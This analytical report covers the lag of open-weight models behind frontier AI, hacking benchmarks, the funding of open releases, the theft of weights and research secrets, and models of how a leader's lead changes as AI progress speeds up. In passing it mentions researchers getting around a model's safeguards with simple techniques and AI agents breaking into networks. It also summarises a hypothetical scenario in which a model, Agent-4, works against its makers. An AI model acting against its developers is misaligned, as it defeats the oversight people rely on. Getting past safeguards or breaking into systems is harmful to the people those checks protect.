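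| Published | Source | Tests | Lag of the best open-weight models (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | 3 on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Mid-2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
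| Jul 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Sep 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| Sep 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Oct 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 at release, 3.1 a month later |

The largest difference is between public and private tests. The analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to pass a given score after a closed model first passed it. They took almost twice as long on private benchmarks. The most likely reason is training on material that resembles the public tests, as DeepSeek may have done with V4 Pro. But the private figure may be too high, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access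 to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could have made the closed frontier look better than it was.

The sources also disagree about the trend. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so both accounts include a sudden drop that winter. They differ on what followed, perhaps because the Artificial Analysis index heavily weights programming and agent tasks, which Chinese developers have concentrated on.

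Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap looks low. Epoch AI equates the gap to 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model that spring, came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro but scored lower. The rise in the estimate from three months to four is also weak evidence that the gap is widening, because Epoch AI revised the index between the two estimates. The difference between o3 and GPT-5 was about 7 points on the index in October 2025 but less than 3 in May 2026.

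If an 8-point gap is closer to seven months than to four, much of the discrepancy with China's average seven-month lag disappears. The rest arises because China's average goes back to 2023, when its companies were more than a year behind GPT-4 and the best open-weight models came from Meta and Mistral. Since the middle of 2024, nearly all the best open-weight models have been Chinese, so the open-weight gap and China's gap now measure almost the same thing.

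### Hacking

Hacking has its own estimates because it is the area where governments worry most about open models. In July 2026, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this second result less because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

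UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, the best open-weight model in general ability at the time. On average it reached step 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven. The network has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the one success shows that K3 can break into small, weakly defended systems once someone gives it initial access.

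The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, including credit for partial progress. K3 never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, while the best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Within weeks, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had advanced open-weight capabilities again. The model is about a ninth of K3's size, and its hacking abilities are close to those of Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got around its safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Zhipu published the weights at the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Barry's estimate of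 a six-to-seven-month lag is less favourable to GLM-5.3 if it is counted from the model's release, because it then puts GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

The months in between helped defenders, as Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. People disagree about whether the world needed this head start. In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote that an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. After a wave of serious security flaws in October, he revisited the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and expects an expensive period of adjustment for the software industry.

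An experiment by Epoch AI explains both Lambert's confidence and his nervousness. Epoch had GLM-5.3 read public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. For about $1,000 each, the model turned them into attacks that worked on six versions of Firefox. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website, and Lambert stresses that finding a flaw is only one of many steps.

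### A gap that opens and closes

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, in which a leading lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model and fast followers then catch up. The researchers therefore reject the search for one average. They divide the history of language models into three eras, test each era's models on benchmarks from that time, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began that era.

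| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mar 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, Jul 2024 | about 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, Sep 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Kimi K2.6, Apr 2026 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | GLM-5.2, Jun 2026 | 6 |

They conclude that the catching-up time halves with each era. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three eras, and the middle figure, 8.5 months, is fragile. On the ECI, the original R1 had passed o1-preview by January 2025, after only four months. If the middle figure is four months, the time fell sharply once and has not fallen since. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on the set they chose, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work.

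In their view, longer safety testing at American labs does not explain the faster catch-up, because the leaders' delays before release have become shorter. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. Even if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, only 114 days passed before it released Fable 5.

There is better evidence for the cycles than for the halving. GPT-4, the first reasoning models and the hacking models of April 2026 each opened a gap that followers then closed. A lag measured late in a cycle is therefore a poor forecast of the lag just after the next new kind of model appears. Most of the lags from mid-2026 were probably measured late in a cycle.

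### Whether cheap models converge on expensive ones

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked whether cheap models would eventually catch up with the leading labs' models if the labs kept spending more on training every year while developers of cheap models never raised their budgets. Cheap models would still improve, because chips and training methods get better for everyone.

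Let P(C) be the score of a model with effective compute C. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of b each year and the cheap developer's by a smaller factor a, both starting from C₀. The gap in scores after t years is:

gap = P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If the score has a ceiling, such as 100%, the gap must shrink to zero because both models approach that ceiling. Without a ceiling, the gap disappears only if P grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows very slowly. The ECI rises roughly in line with log C, so on that scale the gap would keep growing.

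The gap between the same two models can therefore shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose the leader's model fails at 0.1% of the steps in a task and the cheap one at 0.2%. Few users would notice the difference on a single step, but the first model has an even chance of completing 693 steps in a row, and the second only 346. By the paper's estimate, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A user who wants to leave the model alone for a week might pay for that improvement, but one who checks its work after every step would not.

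The best chess programs keep improving, but this matters little to most people because a budget smartphone can already beat the world champion. Some dangerous abilities may be similar. If the harm comes once a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, it matters little how far the frontier has moved past that point, and restricting a rival's compute only delays the rival in reaching it. In other contests, only rank matters. A contract reserved for the best model goes to the leader, however small its lead. Fogelson and colleagues leave such winner-takes-all rewards outside their framework. A military contest between two AI systems might depend more on which is better than on whether either has reached a fixed level of ability.

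A lag measured in months does not depend on the choice of score, since it only compares the dates on which the two sides reached the same level. Under the paper's assumptions, this lag grows without limit. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the low-budget developer's grows threefold, the lag is about one year after two years and two years after four, even on tests where the scores converge. Open-weight models have not fallen steadily further behind in this way. On METR's tasks, Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed ones. The obvious explanation is that the companies behind the best open models do not have fixed budgets, and funding for their compute has kept growing.

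### Who pays for open releases

Publishing a model's weights lets other companies sell access to it without paying to train it. Fireworks, one such company, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. This competition keeps prices low. At the developers' list prices, one attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

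Investors currently cover much of the cost. By CAISI's figures, Zhipu had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a stock market value of $65 billion in July 2026, about 600 times as much. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but a fall in its share price could still make free releases hard to afford. Lambert thinks the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects them to take over repetitive, automated work, which would bring in money for small, specialised models. That money would not necessarily pay for the next frontier-sized model. He also thinks closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, most of which developers of downloadable models never see.

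A developer that needs more revenue can stop publishing the weights of its best models. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, while publishing the weights of other models. Meta also kept Muse Spark's weights private in April 2026, after years of open Llama models, although by October Lambert was listing Muse among the open-weight families. A leader can also publish a weaker model and keep its lead, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scored 9 ECI points higher.

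Developers also hold back weights for safety reasons. Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. During the delay, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. A two-week delay barely changes a lag of months. Moonshot's decision to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro could matter more, because if others follow, the hacking ability of open-weight models will improve more slowly than their other capabilities.

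Governments have so far let developers decide whether to release model weights. Mozilla says the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing, K3.1 Pro would remain the best open-weight model until somebody else published a better one. The nearest American candidate is Amazon, which released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Raschka puts Ergo 175 days behind the frontier at release and about three months behind K3.1 Pro. European developers are further behind. Mistral was more than 16 months behind the frontier in April, and a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights,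 data and code aimed to build a national model rather than catch the leaders. Amazon can fund open models from its other businesses for as long as it likes, but that doesn't guarantee it will, since Meta could also afford to and still kept Muse Spark closed.

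## Espionage and theft

A thief can steal a model's weights even if the developer keeps them private. Unlike a distiller, a thief takes the model itself or the knowledge behind it, and doesn't have to wait for a release. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a spy who copied the weights in that time could have used the model too.

### Weights, methods and designs

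*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, points out that a thief with stolen weights and enough chips can run the model and train it further without doing any of the research that produced it. The thief's lag behind the developer therefore falls to almost zero on the day of the theft.

It does not stay there. Suppose a follower is eight months behind and advances at half the leader's speed. It steals the leader's newest weights, gets them running immediately and builds on them, still at half speed. If r is the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's, then:

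lag t months after the theft = (1 − r) × t

| Months after the theft | Lag with the theft | Lag without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 |

Sixteen months after the theft, the follower is eight months behind again. The theft makes this lag eight months shorter at every later date than it would otherwise have been, but the lag still grows. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level grows twice as fast, reaching eight months only eight months after the theft.

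How long the gap stays closed depends heavily on r, the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's. At 80% of the leader's speed, the follower would take 40 months to fall eight months behind again. China's lag has been roughly constant since 2024, which means an r close to 1, so a gap closed by theft might stay closed for a long time. But Chinese companies got some of that speed by copying American advances, and they would have none left to copy once they caught up.

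The lag also can't be longer than the time since the last theft, because the follower always has at least the model it stole. A spy agency that stole the leader's best model every four months would keep its country no more than four months behind, no matter how slow that country's researchers were.

A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. Dave Banerjee, in a forum post on the motives for stealing weights, argues that a country like Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen OpenAI model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. An unreleased model might be an exception. But a government that wanted the model for hacking would need far fewer chips than a company serving millions of customers.

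Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, including ways to design and train a model, improve it after training, and run it efficiently. A stolen insight can improve every later model the thief trains, though it isn't itself a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

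The RAND report cites estimates that better methods roughly triple effective compute each year, while the amount of computing used to train frontier models grows fivefold. Together they multiply effective compute by about 15 a year, and at that rate a threefold gain takes about five months. A thief who stole a full year of the leader's secret methods, having discovered none of them independently, would therefore gain about five months. A thief who kept stealing new methods as they appeared could match the leader's algorithmic progress, and would fall behind only if short of compute, data or skilled engineers.

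Stolen designs for chips and data centres help more slowly, because the thief has to manufacture the chips and build the data centres before training anything. China's main difficulty is manufacturing enough advanced chips, and stolen designs do little to solve that.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company involved such designs. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him, he began copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, and continued for about a year. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The evidence ran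 to more than 2,000 pages.

Prosecutors said that the Chinese company Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still employed at Google. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. American authorities arrested him in March 2024.

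In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out all seven espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

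The seven remaining counts each carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three entities tied to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in any of the five.

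If a disorganised engineer could copy files for a year, a trained agent with government help could presumably have taken more. But the case is not evidence that stolen designs close a gap quickly, because Zhisuan is not among the Chinese companies with models near the frontier.

### No known theft of frontier weights

There is no publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled intruder can copy the weights and leave the original file unchanged. As SecurityWeek notes in an article on RAND's work, the owner might never find out. A company or government that did find out might keep it secret.

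Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest that stolen weights have not been driving Chinese progress. First, Anthropic, which supports tighter controls on China and has good reason to publicise any theft, attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to Chinese talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Second, if a Chinese company had released a stolen frontier model as its own, that model should have matched the best American one on the ECI, and no Chinese model has. Neither point rules out a government using a stolen model in secret, for example for hacking or weapons research.

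In October 2026 researchers at a group called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said they reached some data in its sales, personnel and IT systems, including meeting notes and Slack messages, but no source code or model weights. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed the access the same day. Breaking into office systems is much easier than copying a frontier model out of a data centre. But algorithmic insights can leak through messages and meeting notes, so a similar break-in to a research team's systems could be damaging even if the weights stayed safe.

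AI has also found weaknesses in networks that should be better protected. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of America's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours" (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The agency declined to comment, but a US official separately confirmed that the model had found flaws.

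The same tools help defenders. Open-weight models trail the best models by months in hacking, so a lab with the best model can search its own networks for weaknesses before most attackers have anything as good. This can help the lab protect its lead in a small way.

### How well labs guard their models

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), sets out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights in 2026.

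| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Protection needed for algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Standard corporate security, with access limited to staff who need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal classification of secrets, monitoring for insider threats, separated networks |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Isolated facilities, government-style vetting, limits on travel and communication |
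| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same kinds of measures, applied more strictly |

Labs do not publish which level they meet, according to *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI on protecting data centres and weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the lower levels. They think developers could probably start on level 3 now. The two highest levels would require large changes to how a lab works, and perhaps government help.

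*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives detailed requirements for the highest security level, with a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to prepare. If that date is realistic, a powerful state that made stealing from an AI lab a top priority would have a good chance of success for at least the next year or two.

Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than weights. A lab can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The RAND team consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways for insights to leak. The experts thought even weak attackers could exploit human sources and careless staff. Some of the most valuable ideas are also among the simplest, which makes them easy to leak. The experts said someone could have given away the attention mechanism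 behind modern language models in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each researcher only the information they need. This helps a leader protect its lead from theft but slows its research, because people can't easily build on work they aren't allowed to see.

### Whether spies can keep up

At the current pace of progress, hoarding discoveries looks like a poor way to keep a lead. A foreign spy agency has months to learn about each new model and try to steal it, while labs are probably years from being able to stop a determined state. Methods also spread through hiring and independent discovery. Some secrets give an advantage for only weeks before competitors find them, although others might last for years. This is a problem for winner-takes-all arguments that rely on the leader stockpiling ideas, such as Kokotajlo's.

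People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that theft would be too slow to keep up with the leader. If automated research let the leader make a year of ordinary progress in a month, weights that took a month to steal and install would be a year out of date at today's pace. A thief with far fewer chips would then fall further behind, because it could run fewer AI researchers. The leader's methods might also become harder to steal, because AI systems would do work that now requires many people to know those methods. But the models would then contain more of the know-how, so a single theft could capture more of it.

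The length of the takeoff matters most here. If it lasts two years, the leader has to keep out a state's spies for that long, probably with security that isn't designed to stop them. If it lasts two months, even mediocre security might hold long enough, unless someone has already placed an agent inside the lab.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, the leading company has a model stolen but later pulls away again. The story is hypothetical, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. OpenBrain, an American company, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses its models to speed up its own research. In early 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model and gives them to DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. DeepCent can then automate much of its research too, but it has less compute, and OpenBrain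 moves on to stronger models. By the autumn DeepCent is about two months behind.

In the story, the theft matters mainly because it keeps the race close, though it never puts China ahead. When evidence appears that Agent-4 is working against its makers, American officials have to weigh a pause against the risk that DeepCent will overtake them.

The outcome in AI 2027 depends on China not stealing a later model as well. A second theft would have cut the gap to almost nothing again, just as American officials were deciding whether to slow down. Such a theft is plausible because OpenBrain does not have good security until near the end of 2027. Theft would also become easier if labs got more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning and less from its size, because a thief would have less data to copy.

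In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the American companies are closer together. OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its domestic rivals in AI research when China, more than six months behind, steals Agent-2. A distant follower that steals from the leader can pass the companies in second and third place in a single step. When American labs are this close, one lab's lead over China depends partly on its American competitors' security, because a spy who can't get into the best-guarded lab can steal a slightly weaker model from another.

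## What happens to a lead when progress speeds up

In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain leads DeepCent by two months. Leads of that length have been ordinary among real AI companies since 2023, and none has given a company lasting power. The lead matters more in the scenario because AI systems do the research and get far more of it done in two months. So how much a short lead matters depends on how fast the leader is progressing, and on whether the lead stays the same length as everyone speeds up.

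### Leads in time and leads in capability

A lead in time is the follower's lag, seen from the leader's side. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's system is on a given day. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader's system better by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

A developer with a six-month lead is 2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, 4 times as capable if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

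This formula needs a quantity with a true zero, such as effective compute. RAND cites estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, and at that rate a six-month lead is a 3.9-fold advantage. If progress ran ten times as fast, six months would contain as much growth as five years do now, and the same lead would be an advantage of about 760,000-fold. The change looks less extreme on the ECI, which rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, but a six-month lead would still go from about 7 points to about 70. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra is 40 points above GPT-4.

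These numbers assume that the lead is still six months after everyone has sped up. If the lead in capability stayed the same instead, the lead in time would shrink to about two and a half weeks. Both can't stay constant when progress speeds up, and much of the disagreement about short leads is over which one is more likely to.

### Kokotajlo's argument from history

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a short lead could be decisive even in a gradual takeoff. He started from a forecast he had heard from Paul Christiano, that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In that scenario, many companies and countries would advance together over several years. Kokotajlo still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

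He began with military history, where iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to about 1910, would have had ten-to-one odds against the whole world of that time, equivalent to a lead of roughly 400 points in a chess-style rating. He concluded that a great power with a 30-year lead over everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past 300 years. He reasoned that if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.

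A project can get such a lead while doing much less research than the rest of the world. Suppose everyone else publishes 1,000 discoveries a year, while the leading project makes 50 and keeps them secret. Each year, the leader can use 1,050 new discoveries and its rivals only 1,000. Its lead grows as long as it keeps its discoveries secret, even though it makes under 5% of the world's total.

Kokotajlo thought a project could keep its secrets for long enough, because spying and leaks depend on people and institutions, and he did not expect them to become 10 to 100 times faster along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. A project could also go without sales for a few years if it had rich backers, as DeepMind had in Google's parent company.

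The historical comparisons are thought experiments that nobody can test, because no country has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others. Kokotajlo also makes an arithmetic slip when he compares a six-month lead during takeoff to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, because multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

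### Why he withdrew it

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), withdrew the argument because of a different mistake, which he says none of his critics had noticed. He had treated a lead in hoarded ideas as if it were a lead in time. A project's lead in ideas is how many more ideas it can use than its rival, while its lead in time, the forward-looking gap, is how long the rival will need to get as many ideas as the leader has now.

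He explains the difference with two identical cars that join a motorway one after the other. Suppose they start three seconds apart and both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The first is 13.5 metres ahead when the second starts, and 90 metres ahead once both have reached 30 metres per second. The distance has grown almost sevenfold, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If every project keeps its discoveries to itself, the leader's lead in ideas will grow in the same way, while its lead in time stays constant.

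But most projects do not rely mainly on their own discoveries. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, which its rivals can also use. In the analogy, a strong wind now supplies 90% of both cars' acceleration. The distance between them still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a lot. For example, a leader with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead of a rival that gains 100 ideas a year. If public research becomes ten times faster and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

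Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during takeoff, and that a leader might have one at the start. But he gave up the claim that the leader had a reasonable chance of keeping it.

### Christiano's view and the lead in ideas

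Christiano (2018) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds a real one. The slightly worse AGI would already have transformed the world by then, providing almost the same economic growth and military power as a real one. The first project to build a real AGI would therefore face rivals that already had something nearly as good.

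This objection is strongest against a single sudden breakthrough. It is weaker once progress is very fast, because a system slightly worse than the leader's may then be only a few days older, and a rival several months behind would have a much worse one. Kokotajlo also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. But Christiano rejected the idea that a single company could do the same by hoarding its technology, because rivals that sold theirs could spend the money on research and overtake it.

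A commenter on the 2021 review asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and said that tying power to ideas would probably make a better model. He had argued that a project needs a shorter lead in time as progress speeds up, which is what one would expect if a lead of a fixed number of ideas gave a fixed advantage.

The table shows what this means for a leader that starts three years ahead, assuming a 30-year lead would be decisive at the pace of the Industrial Revolution.

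| Pace of progress | Decisive lead | Actual lead if every project hoards its discoveries | Actual lead if the leader's stock of secrets stays the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 30 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 10 times faster | 3 years | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 100 times faster | 0.3 years | 3 years | 0.03 years (11 days) |

If every project hoards its discoveries, the leader's advantage becomes decisive once progress is ten times faster. If the stock of secrets stays the same size, the leader has a tenth of the lead it needs, however fast progress becomes. So Kokotajlo was right to withdraw the claim that acceleration makes an ordinary lead decisive. But a shrinking lead, measured in time, does not by itself show that the leader is losing power.

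Time still limits what the leader can do with its advantage. Eleven days may be enough to carry out a cyberattack but not to build factories or an army.

Another commenter suggested that technological progress might speed up much more than leaks and spying, making it easier to accumulate many secrets. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. The model described next can address that question because it separates a follower's own research from what the follower learns from the leader.

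### A follower that learns from the leader

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model to study how long an agreement to pause AI development could hold. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower progresses in two ways:

follower's speed = a + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. The second term is diffusion, which is everything the follower learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, so its contribution shrinks toward zero as the follower catches up.

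Suppose that the leader stops when the gap is G, and that *a* stays constant. The gap then shrinks at speed a + δG, which falls as G falls. Adding up the time for each small step from the initial gap G₀ to zero gives the catch-up time:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The number u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. Gan compares the catch-up time with the raw lead, which is the initial gap divided by the follower's current speed:

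raw lead = G₀ / (a + δG₀)

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

If the follower learns nothing from the leader, u is close to zero and the ratio is 1. If diffusion and the follower's own research contribute equally, the ratio is 1.4. If diffusion contributes four times as much, the ratio is about 2.

For example, a follower might be 5 ECI points behind and gain 10 points a year, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion. The raw lead is six months, but the catch-up time is 12 months. Against a stationary leader, the follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months but needs more than eight for the second half, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks. A follower that keeps pace mainly by copying is therefore further from overtaking than its lag suggests.

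Leaders do not normally stop, and the same equation shows what happens when they continue at a steady speed v. The gap settles at the level where diffusion makes up exactly the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's own research:

long-run gap = (v − a) / δ

In the example, the leader gains 10 points a year and the follower keeps pace, so the gap stays at 5 points. The table shows where the gap would settle if different parts of the process became ten times as fast.

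| What becomes ten times as fast | Long-run gap | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 points | 6 months |
| The leader's research only | 61 points | about 7 months |
| Both sides' research | 50 points | 6 months |
| Both sides' research and diffusion | 5 points | about 18 days |

If research speeds up tenfold on both sides but diffusion, the rate at which followers learn from the leader, doesn't change, the lead in time stays the same and the lead in capability grows tenfold, as in Kokotajlo's example of two cars. If diffusion also speeds up tenfold, the lead in capability stays the same and the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo's correction therefore depends on whether followers learn from the leader faster as research accelerates.

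If only the leader's research speeds up, its lead in time barely changes. At a steady speed, that lead can never settle above 1/δ, which is seven and a half months in this example. The capability gap, however, becomes 12 times as large. Someone who measured only the lead in months would see almost no sign that the leader was pulling away.

The gap also takes time to reach its long-run level. With δ at its original value, the gap moves half the remaining distance to that level about every five months. A takeoff lasting only a few months would end before the gap settled there.

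Diffusion may speed up because AI systems could help followers interpret papers, reproduce experiments and break into the leader's networks. But the leader can slow it by withholding its best models or hiding their reasoning, as Anthropic has begun to do. Gan assumes that diffusion closes the same fraction of the gap every month throughout the takeoff. If AI would make copying faster, this assumption favors the leader.

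### Six months in an 18-month takeoff

In another version of Gan's model, progress accelerates. Its capability index runs from 0, where AI systems automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. The leader's compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the speed of progress. Better AI also makes research more productive. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at an index of 1 as at 0.

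Under these assumptions, the leader takes about 15 months to reach the middle of the index and three more to reach the end. It covers the last quarter in one month.

The table compares two followers that both start six months behind. One stays six months behind, and the other progresses according to Gan's equation, solved numerically here with his published values.

| Month | Leader | Follower exactly six months behind | Follower in Gan's model | Lead in time over Gan's follower (months) |
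|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.9 |
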